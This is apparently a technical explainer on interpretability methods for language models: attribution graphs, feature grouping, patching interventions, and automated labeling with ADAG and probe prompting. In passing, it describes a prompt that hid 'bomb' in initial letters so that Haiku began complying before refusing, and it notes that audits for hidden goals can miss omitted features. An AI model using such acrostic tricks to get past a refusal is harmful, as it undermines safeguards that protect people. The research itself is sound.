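Because of feature splitting, two graphs can show much the same mechanism with different features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The groups of multilingual features in their diagrams contained 27 features in total. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Someone comparing the graphs feature by feature would miss much of what they share. Comparing them group by group works better, but the result then depends on how the person grouped the features.

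People also group nodes because some repeat the same information. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer. Normalisation then makes information from early layers fade unless later layers write it again, which may be why the per-layer graph had a chain of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder can merge such a chain, but not the separate nodes for a feature active on several neighbouring tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found that these nodes usually have similar edges.

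Ameisen and colleagues think dictionaries should contain both general and specific features, and other researchers have proposed designs for such dictionaries. These could reduce the need to group features by hand, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular diagram needs "Texas", "US state" or "place".

### Two kinds of clustering that fell short

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping with methods that included clustering features by their decoder vectors and by the graph's matrix of edge weights. They mention these attempts only briefly and say that no method covered the full range of groups they needed.

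Decoder vectors are probably a poor basis for clustering features because they are the same on every prompt. A clustering based on them can't merge the three "Digital" features on a prompt where only the first letter matters and also separate them on a prompt where something else matters.

Edges change with the prompt, and grouping features by their edges would probably have worked well for the "Digital" features. But features with similar edges can have different meanings. In the Dallas graph, the "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin" directly and through the "say Austin" features. A program that looked mainly at outgoing edges might merge them, and the diagram would no longer distinguish the state from the kind of answer required. Conversely, features that repeat the same information in successive layers get their input from different places.

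### Arrows between groups

Once a person has made the groups, a program can compute the arrows between them. For a source group S and a target group T, Ameisen and colleagues use

edge(S → T) = Σₜ [e(t) · Σₛ A′(t, s)] / Σₜ e(t)

where t runs over the features in T and s over those in S. As in the influence calculation, A′(t, s) is the share of t's input that comes from s. The weight e(t), which the paper calls "frac_external", is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. The formula adds up what each target feature receives from S and averages the totals, giving less weight to features that mostly receive input from their own group.

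Suppose that T contains two features. The first gets half its input from S and half from other groups. The second gets 80% of its input from the first, 10% from S and 10% from elsewhere. Their weights are 1 and 0.2, so the edge is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2 ≈ 0.43

A plain average would give 0.3, making the connection look weaker just because the second feature largely repeats the first.

The arithmetic is automatic, but its result depends on how the researcher groups the features. Moving the second feature out of T would raise the edge to 0.5. Splitting S into two groups that contribute equally would instead produce two edges of about 0.22, and a diagram that shows only edges above 0.3 would show neither.

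### What to leave out

Most features in a pruned graph never reach the final diagram. People grouped about 34 features in each of the 15 annotated graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives about 585 as the typical number of features left after pruning at a 70% influence threshold, and 34 is about 6% of that.

Some of the omitted features are "boring", as Lindsey and colleagues put it. Graphs for addition contain many features that only indicate that the prompt is about maths or promote numbers in general. These features are essential for getting a numerical answer, but they don't explain why 36 + 59 gives 95 and not 94. The researchers also left out some weaker effects. For the French version of the "small" prompt, they dropped a group of "predict size" features from the simpler diagram.

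A person may also overlook features that don't fit what they expect to find. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes how users of its public tool build a smaller graph from their hypotheses about the model's reasoning, then test it.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary parts on purpose. They also didn't measure how coherent their supernodes were, and left that for readers to judge. The completeness and replacement scores they published therefore describe the graphs before a person simplified them, and don't show whether the features missing from the diagrams were important.

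A more systematic proposal is to trace a family of related prompts and ignore the features that appear in all of them. For sums, this would remove the feature for "this is a maths problem" but keep the one for "the first number ends in 6". The researcher would no longer have to judge which features are interesting, but would still have to choose the family of prompts.

### Which inactive features to add

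Lindsey and colleagues compared two prompts to find the "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. When they asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, its reply was "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, its reply was an apology for not finding a record of such a person.

In the Batkin graph, the "can't answer" features promoted the apology. They received input from features that are active whenever a user talks to the assistant, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further. On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive, and the researchers found that features for known answers and familiar names were suppressing them.

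The researchers chose the second prompt themselves and used it to decide which inactive features to add to the Jordan graph. If they had compared Jordan with a famous musician instead, they would probably have found features for sport and music and missed the features that represent not knowing.

The same problem arose with a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply before it refused. The graph couldn't show why Haiku hadn't refused sooner, because it didn't include the features that might have triggered a refusal. The researchers compared the prompt with a plain request and found two plausible candidates. Both were active on the word "bomb", but only at about 30% and 10% of their maximum activation on the plain request.

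With tens of millions of inactive features to choose from, researchers can add only those they already suspect. This makes the method less able to reveal things nobody was looking for, which is its main advantage. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and listing the inactive ones that switch on. This could find a feature suppressed by a single other feature, but it would miss one suppressed by two features if either is enough to keep it off, much as patching one attention head can miss a head that has a backup.

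### How long it takes

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* cites Lindsey and colleagues for the claim that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours. Lindsey and colleagues made the more limited claim that, when the method works, someone with a trained eye can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer, and so does learning to use the interface. The figure is therefore experienced users' estimate of how long it takes to understand a graph when the method works, which is not quite the same as annotating it fully.

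Only about a quarter of the prompts gave satisfying insight, so researchers would spend four to eight hours per useful graph if failures took as long as successes. The real figure may be lower, since an experienced researcher can probably abandon a hopeless graph early.

Each graph takes a person one to two hours to analyse, which Lindsey and colleagues point out is far quicker than starting a research project from scratch. That is manageable for a single puzzling behaviour, but a thousand graphs would take one person 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or roughly six months to a year of full-time work. Anyone who wants to survey a model's behaviour across many prompts needs a faster method.

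### Do people pick the features that matter?

People may prefer features that are easy to label. Some evidence about the effect of this preference comes from Geneformer, a transformer trained on single-cell gene activity, with genes as its tokens. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov chose 120 sparse autoencoder features, 30 at each of four layers, that matched known biology particularly well. Switching off each feature and recording which later features changed produced 52,116 edges.

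*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced all 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active often enough to measure. This produced 1,393,850 edges, 27 times as many as an earlier tracing.

That ratio isn't a like-for-like comparison. The second paper attributes the 52,116 edges to 30 features at layer 5, whereas the first gives them as the total for all 120. The two studies also used different numbers of cells and measured effects at different numbers of later layers.

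A fairer comparison is the average number of edges per feature to the same later layer. The 30 features chosen at layer 5 averaged 191 edges to layer 6, while all 4,065 features averaged 171. For layer 17, the averages were 62 and 63. The chosen features were therefore fairly typical, and most of the extra edges came from tracing over a hundred times as many features.

Of the 20 features with the most edges, eight matched nothing in the biological databases that Kendiukhov used. This is about what one would expect by chance, since 46% of all the features matched nothing, so whether a feature had a recognisable meaning was not a good guide to how connected it was. A researcher who traced only features with a known meaning would have missed all eight.

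This applies only partly to language models. In an attribution graph, a program ranks the active features by influence before a person chooses any, so an important feature isn't missing just because nobody could name it. The bias can still enter if the person drawing the diagram leaves out influential features they don't understand. The Geneformer study doesn't show how often this happens, and it counted edges rather than measuring influence on a particular answer. Arora and colleagues ran this risk when they picked neurons from their Dallas circuit because the neurons had meaningful descriptions. Researchers could measure the bias directly by comparing the influence of the features they left out with that of the features they kept.

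### Graphs as hypotheses

Lindsey and colleagues defend their approach by treating graphs as a source of hypotheses, which they then test on the original model. A diagram can therefore lead to a real discovery even if it is incomplete and partly subjective. They call their case studies existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in one context but doesn't guarantee that it operates in others.

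In a joint account with researchers from several organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues similarly argue that mechanisms inside models are often hard to guess in advance. Researchers therefore first need a way to look at the data with few assumptions, and can then run more targeted experiments. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also treats circuit tracing as a first step. It gives the example of planning in poems, which researchers found using attribution graphs and interventions and which later papers studied in more depth.

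The poem is also good evidence that researchers don't just find what they expect, since Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise its rhyme. They say many of their other results surprised them too, but acknowledge that this judgement is subjective because they did not register their predictions beforehand.

Testing a diagram by changing activations is better at catching mistakes than omissions. If a researcher gives a group of features the wrong label, changing its activation may produce an unexpected result and expose the error. If the researcher leaves an important group out, every test of the remaining groups may still succeed. Such an omission is acceptable when the aim is to show that a model sometimes plans its rhymes, but it is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues accept this, and say that if their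 current methods found no problem in a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

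## How a chosen group of features is tested

Researchers test a group of features by changing their activations in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, unlike an ordinary transcoder feature, which writes to only one, so the researcher also has to decide which layers to include in the change.

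### Constrained patching

In both of Anthropic's 2025 papers, the researchers used a procedure that Ameisen and colleagues call constrained patching. For one feature, it works as follows.

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the MLP outputs and the feature's activation a.
2. Choose a multiplier M and a range of layers. Setting M to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses the feature's sign.
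3. For each layer l in the range, calculate a new MLP output from the recorded output yₗ and the vector dₗ that the feature writes there: new yₗ = yₗ + (M − 1) · a · dₗ.
4. Run the model again with the recorded attention patterns, using the new outputs in place of whatever the MLPs in the range would have computed. The MLPs after the range work as usual.
5. Compare the later features and the logits with those from the first run.

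For a group, the program adds up the changes for all the members.

Suppose a feature reads at layer 1 and the range covers layers 1 to 5. The patch may alter a feature at layer 3, but this can't affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5, because the program has already fixed them. Only the MLPs from layer 6 onwards can change in response. A wider range therefore includes more of what the feature writes but leaves fewer layers that can respond. If the range extended to the last layer, the experiment would no longer test how the model responds.

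Researchers can also use the graph to predict how the result should depend on the range of layers. On the prompt that 18L completes with "DAG", the "Analytics" features work mostly through groups such as "say DA_", at layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before the range reached layer 13. They expected it to shrink after that, because a range that covers the later groups stops them from passing the change on.

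### Double counting and iterative patching

Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding the change at every layer while the model runs, though simpler, can count a feature's effect twice. In an invented example, a feature accounts for 1 unit of the MLP output at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP produces its unit only because it reads the one from layer 2. If a researcher subtracts 1 at layer 2, the output at layer 3 already falls by 1 as a result. Subtracting the feature's layer-3 contribution as well makes it fall by 2. If layer 4 depends on layer 3 in the same way, its output falls by 2 in response and by 1 more from the patch, so the error grows with each layer. Constrained patching lowers each of the three outputs by 1.

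Iterative patching lets the effects of a change spread inside the range. The program changes the feature, then recomputes the features one layer at a time from the altered residual stream until the end of the range. It then puts the resulting vector back into the original model. This captures indirect effects, but only as the transcoder represents them, and errors can build up through the repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking an arrow in a graph because it limits indirect effects.

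The *circuit-tracer* library uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching. For their Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching across layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all the features they changed to have an effect. Two people who set the same feature to the same value may get different results if they use different methods or layers, so a report of an intervention needs to include the method, the layers and the strength.

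### Suppressing a digit in 36 + 59

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes to the answer. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes and leads to features for a sum near 92. The other uses their final digits. Its "_6" and "_9" features, where the underscore stands for any digit, activate "_6 + _9" features, which activate features for a sum ending in 5. The two routes combine to give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group in turn. Reversing "_6" suppressed all the later groups on the final-digit route and left the approximate route mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. Without the 6, the model may have added the 9 to itself. This would give 18, which ends in 8, while the approximate route still supplies the first digit of 98.

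By the same reasoning, reversing "_9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise against concluding much from the 98.

The two results support the division into routes, since in both cases the tens digit stayed the same and the final digit changed. When the researchers suppressed the approximate-size features instead, the approximate route weakened and the final-digit route was unaffected. But the diagram doesn't explain why the new digits were 8 and 1. Reversing the "_6" features gives the later layers an unusual vector, not the representation of a number ending in another digit, and their response may have little to do with normal addition.

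Replacing one group with another is a more demanding test because the researcher can predict the new answer. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*, which Haiku completes with the year 1995. They replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, which should give a final digit of 8. The model's answer changed to 1998.

### Results that the method nearly guarantees

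Some confirmations are much less impressive than they look. Constrained patching holds the attention patterns fixed, so a direct effect stays proportional to the source's activation. If the range ends at the layer where the target reads from the stream, the change in the target's preactivation has to be

(M − 1) × edge weight

apart from any change in normalisation. Take the invented target from earlier, with a preactivation of 1.4 and an edge of 1.5 from its main source. Reversing the source's sign changes the preactivation by −2 × 1.5 = −3, to −1.6, and the target switches off. Nobody needs to run the model to find this out. The calculation would work just as well for features with no recognisable meaning.

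If the range ends earlier, the layers in between can react, so the result is no longer certain. Ameisen and colleagues still describe direct effects as nearly guaranteed when attention is frozen, and they treat effects further along the chain as the real test. Suppose a graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. When researchers suppress A, they can expect B to drop, so the informative results are the changes in C and the answer.

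Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why those later effects can fail to appear. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or the original model may not contain the indirect effect. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. In the *Polymer* example, suppressing the "_6 + _9" feature had only a weak direct effect on the answer. It changed the answer mainly through the later sum and output features, so the answer might not have changed.

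Testing each arrow separately would not be enough either. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains that causal dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. For example, if A raises C by 2 through B and lowers it by 2 directly, removing A leaves C unchanged. A full graph would include the direct negative edge, but a person who left it out of the diagram would wrongly predict that removing A lowers C.

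Constrained patching can also miss errors introduced by the cross-layer transcoder. If a feature writes at several layers what the original model computes in successive steps, the patch imposes the results of all those steps at once. This may be true of the Copenhagen features, so a test of their direct edges could succeed even if the graph left out steps that the model uses.

### Layers, strengths and other choices

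The experimenter has a lot of freedom in setting up a test. In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tried different end layers for each group and used the one that suppressed the answer most. This is a reasonable way to find where a group acts, but it means the reported effect is the largest of several attempts.

They also usually multiplied activations by a negative number, because setting them to zero often changed the answer too little. They suspect that the intervention captures the mechanism incompletely even when the features play the expected role. For instance, some of the information about Texas might be in an error node and remain after every "Texas" feature is removed. A negative multiple can compensate for what remains, but it also adds a signal that was never there, so the result doesn't show what the model does when the feature is simply absent.

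The strength needed to see a clear effect varies from group to group. In the acronym prompt, suppressing "say _A" at −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, and the researchers had to go to −5 to see a larger one. They point out that this group has a single feature, while "say D_" has six, and that it acts on the answer through "say DA_". This explanation is plausible, but they would probably have looked for another if the effect had still been minor at −5. Using the same strength for all groups would make the results easier to compare.

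Adding features that were inactive on the prompt can require an even stronger intervention. To make Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, Lindsey and colleagues injected "synonym" features at six times their activation on a prompt that asks for a synonym. The answer switched at about four times that activation, and the threshold was similar in English, French and Chinese. This similarity across languages is more informative than success at one hand-picked strength, though four times the usual activation is still outside the model's normal range.

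Amplifying features more strongly doesn't always make an intervention work better. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, swapped one entity for another in Gemma 2 2B, first multiplying the new entity's features by 20. When this failed, they searched for a better multiplier, and most successful ones were near 2.4 or 6.9. A swap from Ohio to Oklahoma produced a fragment of computer code at 20 but worked at 5. None of 80 swaps that had narrowly failed succeeded at multipliers of 50, 100 or 200. These multipliers aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Birardi and Paulo added each feature's output to the residual stream at the later layers and let attention change.

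Trying many layer ranges and strengths makes it easier to find an effect by chance. Ten layer ranges at five strengths give 50 opportunities. Lindsey and colleagues limited one source of bias by fixing their labels and groups before the experiments. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of circuits in an image-generation model, limited another by keeping those of its roughly 150 graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. Fixing the layers and strengths in advance as well would give stronger evidence.

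### Checks over many features

Ameisen and colleagues also ran checks that didn't depend on choosing an interesting group. One compared influence with the effect of removing a feature, for every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, and found the rank correlation of 0.72. This suggests that a graph shows fairly well which later features a removal will affect most.

The figure includes nearly guaranteed direct effects. The researchers also ignored the direction of each change, so the check doesn't show whether the graph correctly separates activation from suppression. They patched each feature over the layer where it reads and the next two layers, a choice they call arbitrary.

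In a broader check, the researchers compared the whole local replacement model with the original. They froze attention in both models and made the same small change inside each at one token position. The change was a random vector, a feature's encoder vector, or the result of altering an earlier feature. They then compared how the vectors in each model shifted at every later layer.

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions, so 0.8 is clear agreement but not a close match. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. With other layers and types of change, the similarity one layer after the intervention was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

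The direction of the shift became gradually less accurate over later layers, and its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, since the original model rescales a vector that has grown longer and the replacement doesn't. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. Per-layer transcoders had similar directional accuracy, so switching to them would not solve the problem.

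These findings seem to conflict with the many successful interventions in the case studies. One likely reason is that the case studies use a much less demanding test. The researchers typically change several features at once and check whether other groups of features and the answer go up or down, which Ameisen and colleagues themselves call very coarse validation. A graph can pass that test while being wrong about the size of most individual effects.

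A successful test therefore supports a claim such as "the 'Texas' group helps produce 'Austin'". It doesn't show that every feature in the group contributes, because two of the six might produce the whole effect. Removing the features one at a time could help, but a feature that contributes may seem useless if another compensates for its removal. For a single feature, the checks support a rough ranking of its effects over the next few layers, but they are much weaker evidence of its effects in later layers.

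### Why a random group is needed for comparison

Changing almost any set of features strongly enough can disrupt a model, so a clear change in the answer may have little to do with what the chosen features mean. To find out how much of the effect is disruption, researchers can repeat the intervention with a random group of features.

The random group has to match the chosen one closely. If it had fewer features, it would probably do less damage, and if its features were at other layers, the later layers could compensate more or less for the change. Birardi and Paulo therefore gave each random group the same number of features at each layer as the labelled group, and drew them from outside all the groups related to the task. They used the same multipliers and extended the search for a better strength to the random groups. Without that search, the labelled features would have had more chances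 to succeed.

In three of the four subject areas, the random groups suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. A fall in the probability of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the "Texas" features. But the labelled groups redirected the model to the intended new answer far more often than the random groups, which rarely did so, and a change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is therefore much harder to produce by accident.

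Random features may still be too weak a comparison, because many have little influence on the model's output for the prompt. Birardi and Paulo also compared each labelled group with the highest-ranked features in the graph, adding features until their total influence matched the labelled group's. This leaves the grouping by meaning as the main difference between the two sets. If both had redirected the model equally well, the labels would have added nothing useful to the ranking.

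Researchers can also keep the features the same and change where they intervene. In the poem about the rabbit, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break, where planning appeared in the graph. If the strength of the intervention alone had caused the change, intervening at other tokens should have changed the word too. They then injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases.

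## Grouping features automatically by how they behave

Ameisen and colleagues did not get all the groups they needed from clustering. Two later systems group features automatically by measuring how they behave. ADAG ("Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs") compares features by which words of the prompt activate them and which answers they promote. Probe prompting tests features on a few new prompts and sorts them by how they respond. Both use more information than the pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, which groups features by their written descriptions alone.

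### Attribution profiles

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first traces circuits of MLP neurons with RelP, as in the team's earlier work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its grouping method would also work on transcoder features.

People usually label a feature by looking at the text where it is active and the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues object that this shows only what happens near the token where the feature is active. They took 128 random neurons from each layer and traced their strongest activations back through the preceding text. The previous eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. Effects can be distant too, since in more than half of the cases they checked, the neuron in the earliest layer that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position in the text.

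ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile, which covers the whole prompt and the likely answers. For a neuron with activation a, the profile has two parts:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to answer j = a · ∂zⱼ/∂a

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and zⱼ is the logit of answer j. The program normally uses the five most likely next tokens as the answers. Each number is the usual product of a value and a gradient, but unlike an edge in the graph, it also includes effects that pass through other neurons.

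### Keeping opposite effects apart

To compare two neurons on a prompt, the program calculates the cosine similarity p of their input attributions and the cosine similarity q of their output contributions. It sets any negative value to zero, then combines the two with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

If both values are zero, the similarity is zero. The program averages the results over all prompts where both neurons are in the circuit.

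Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so that p = 1 and q = −1. The harmonic mean gives them a similarity of zero. An ordinary average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would give 0.5 and might put them in the same group. In a less extreme case, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the harmonic mean gives 0.18, while an ordinary average gives 0.5.

Grouping features this way deals with two problems from the Dallas graph in Haiku. A late feature that is active when "Austin" is likely but lowers its probability would no longer be grouped with the "say Austin" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin", but they would stay in separate groups because they get their input from different words.

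But a profile leaves out the steps between input and output. Neurons for Dallas and neurons for Texas can both get most of their input from the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", so their profiles look alike. In Llama's circuit for the Dallas question, ADAG produced a group called "Dallas Texas" and no group for either place alone, whereas people had separated the two. ADAG seems to have merged the steps that made this example interesting.

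### From similarities to groups

The program groups the neurons with spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network. Let S be the matrix of similarities and D a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of S. The program calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron a position in k dimensions, with strongly linked neurons close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the neurons into k groups.

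Arora and colleagues set k by hand, choosing 64 for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition. A person therefore still chooses how finely the program groups the neurons.

The researchers compared several ways of grouping the neurons from the capitals questions. The table shows the results for 64 groups. Size variation is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean, so a high value means a few groups are much larger than the rest. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are much closer to their own group than to any other. The last column gives the share of pairs of neurons in the same group that have opposite effects on every answer.

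| Method | Size variation | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, without dividing by D | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| k-means on the profiles directly | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

The harmonic mean is only slightly better than the ordinary mean. Normalising by D matters much more, since without it ADAG produces very uneven groups that often mix opposite effects. A silhouette score of 0.19 is low, so even the best method doesn't find sharply separated groups. All three measures are based on the assumption that a good group is balanced and has similar profiles, and none tests whether a person would find the groups useful.

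### Scoring the descriptions

To describe a group, ADAG averages the profiles of its neurons. For the inputs, a language model called the explainer receives prompts with the most important tokens marked and proposes a description. Another model, the simulator, receives the description and the unmarked prompts and predicts how much each token matters. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. ADAG uses a similar procedure for the outputs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. It keeps the best-scoring descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses them into a label of a few words.

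The researchers compared these descriptions with human ones on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same examples the explainer received, and the simulator scored both sets.

| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, machine | Outputs, human | Outputs, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
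| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

For inputs, the human and machine descriptions have nearly equal average scores, and each scored higher on four groups. For outputs, the machine descriptions scored higher on seven groups and tied on the eighth. But the machine's score is the best of 20 attempts. Arora and colleagues found that increasing the attempts from 5 to 20 substantially improved the machine's input descriptions, so a person who could test 20 wordings against the simulator might also do better.

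The score also may not measure what a reader needs. A description scores well if it helps a language model predict numbers for a set of prompts, and the explainer has already seen those prompts with the answers marked. Some of the highest-scoring descriptions are odd, such as the one for the inputs of the "Dallas Texas" group, which gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location.

The short labels can also vary. In ADAG's results for the capitals questions, one group is labeled "Los Angeles California" in the experiments and "state tokens" in the list of descriptions. Readers who saw only one of these labels would form quite different ideas of what the group does, depending on which one they saw.

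### Switching off ADAG's groups

Arora and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions and then set each group's activations to zero. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", its top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Removing an inhibitory group, "not[southern capitals]", raised the probability of "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%.

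These changes fit the labels well and resemble the results the researchers got with groups made by hand. However, the researchers didn't compare the groups with random ones of the same size. The circuit is also harder to read than a diagram made by hand. It contains 25 of the 64 groups, including "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo", and only the two groups above had a large effect when removed. ADAG groups the neurons for a whole set of questions at once, so groups that matter for other states also appear in the Dallas circuit.

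Other questions gave mixed results. When the city was Los Angeles, removing "capital city first token" again changed the answer from the capital to the state. But removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, so enough information about California must have remained elsewhere in the model. For Savannah, the model's top answer seems to have been "Georgia", which is wrong, before anything was removed. Removing a group called "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, as its label suggests.

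The labels can be misleading. In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, removing a group called "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. Arora and colleagues describe this group as a broad one for capitals, but a person simplifying the Dallas diagram by its labels might well have left it out.

ADAG analysed Llama's circuits for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The groups in the circuit for 18 + 24 had plausible labels, such as "sums near 42", which often matched maps of when the groups were active. But removing a group or doubling its activation never changed the model's top answer from 42. Removing the group labelled "correct large addition" lowered the probability of 42 the most, to 70.3%. The model may combine many rough methods of adding, so that no single one is necessary. Dividing the circuit into 256 groups may also have separated neurons that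 needed to be tested together.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a case where Llama gave harmful medical advice, and found groups of neurons that strongly affected how often it did so.

### Probe prompts and activation signatures

Probe prompting needs only a feature's activations. Birardi introduced the method in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Birardi and Paulo's June 2026 revision, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, added about 45,000 entity swaps in Gemma 2 2B.

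The program first keeps the most influential features in an attribution graph. A language model then reads the prompt and lists concepts that might matter, such as Dallas, Texas and capital. A person checks the list, and the program writes a short sentence, called a probe prompt, for each concept. One probe prompt for the Dallas graph is "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas." The probe prompts change the content but keep words like "is", because features that promote an answer are often active on the word just before it.

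The program runs the features on these sentences and summarises each one's responses in an activation signature. This records which token the feature responds to most strongly, how often the peak falls on the same token, and how concentrated the activation is. For concentration it uses

sparsity = (peak − mean) / peak

A feature with activations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on five tokens has a sparsity of 0.8, while one with activations of 10, 8, 6, 8 and 8 has a sparsity of 0.2.

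### Four roles and a name

Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles. The main thresholds in the 2025 version were as follows.

- Dictionary features respond to one particular word, with their peak on that word in at least 80% of the probes.
- Concept features respond to several related words. One peaked on "Hopper", "painter" and "painting" in sentences about the artist Edward Hopper.
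- Relationship features are active across much of the sentence, with a median sparsity below 0.45.
- "Say" features promote a coming word. At least half of their peaks are on function words such as "is", they peak there consistently, and they are at layer 7 or later.

The names also come from rules. Dictionary and concept features are named after the content word on which they are most active. For a "say" feature, the program looks for a content word near the peak, searching forwards from "is" and backwards from "of". For example, a feature that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" becomes "Say (Austin)". Relationship features get names like "(capital) related". Features with the same role and name form a supernode, so the user doesn't have to set the number of groups, as they do in ADAG.

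A user can trace every assignment to a particular rule, which is harder with a clustering algorithm. The names can also be more relevant to the prompt than general descriptions. Birardi gives an example in a LessWrong post with almost the same title, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. One feature had the automatic description "AssemblyCulture", but probe prompting named it "(texas) related", and the text that activated it most was a Texas government document.

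Birardi and Paulo tested how sensitive the rules were by moving each main threshold up or down by 10%. This changed the roles of at most 1.5% of about 8,000 features, so the exact thresholds matter little. The choice of four roles is less well supported. Clustering algorithms applied to the same measurements found between 8 and 13 natural groups, and the dictionary role in particular seems to combine two different kinds of feature.

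Using activations alone can also mislabel features, because it ignores which answers they promote. For example, the late Haiku feature that works against "Austin" would probably be labeled "Say (Austin)". The rules also depend on a hand-written list of function words. On a French version of the "opposite of small" prompt, the English list and probes produced no valid groups. Adding French function words and probes improved the results.

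### The human Dallas annotation as a benchmark

For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo could compare their groups with a public human annotation on Neuronpedia, which they say is the only one available for any circuit in their datasets.

| Grouping | Features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 458 of 1,182 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

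The automatic version has higher scores, but it includes about 22 times as many features. Both scores treat features outside the supernodes as errors, so including more features generally raises the scores. A program could score even higher by putting all 1,182 features into one useless group. The handmade groups did fairly well for their size, with a completeness score of 0.70 from less than 2% of the features.

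The scores also don't depend on how the chosen features are divided. Birardi grouped the same features in the Michael Jordan graph by probe prompting, by the similarity of their activations, and by their layer and influence, and all three groupings got nearly identical scores.

Birardi compared the groupings by measuring how often the features in a group peaked on the same token. The results were 0.425 for probe prompting, 0.183 for activation similarity and 0.301 for layer and influence. This test favors probe prompting, since its rules use the peak token to form and name groups. Causal tests are more informative because they can fail even when a group looks coherent.

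### Replacing other states with Texas

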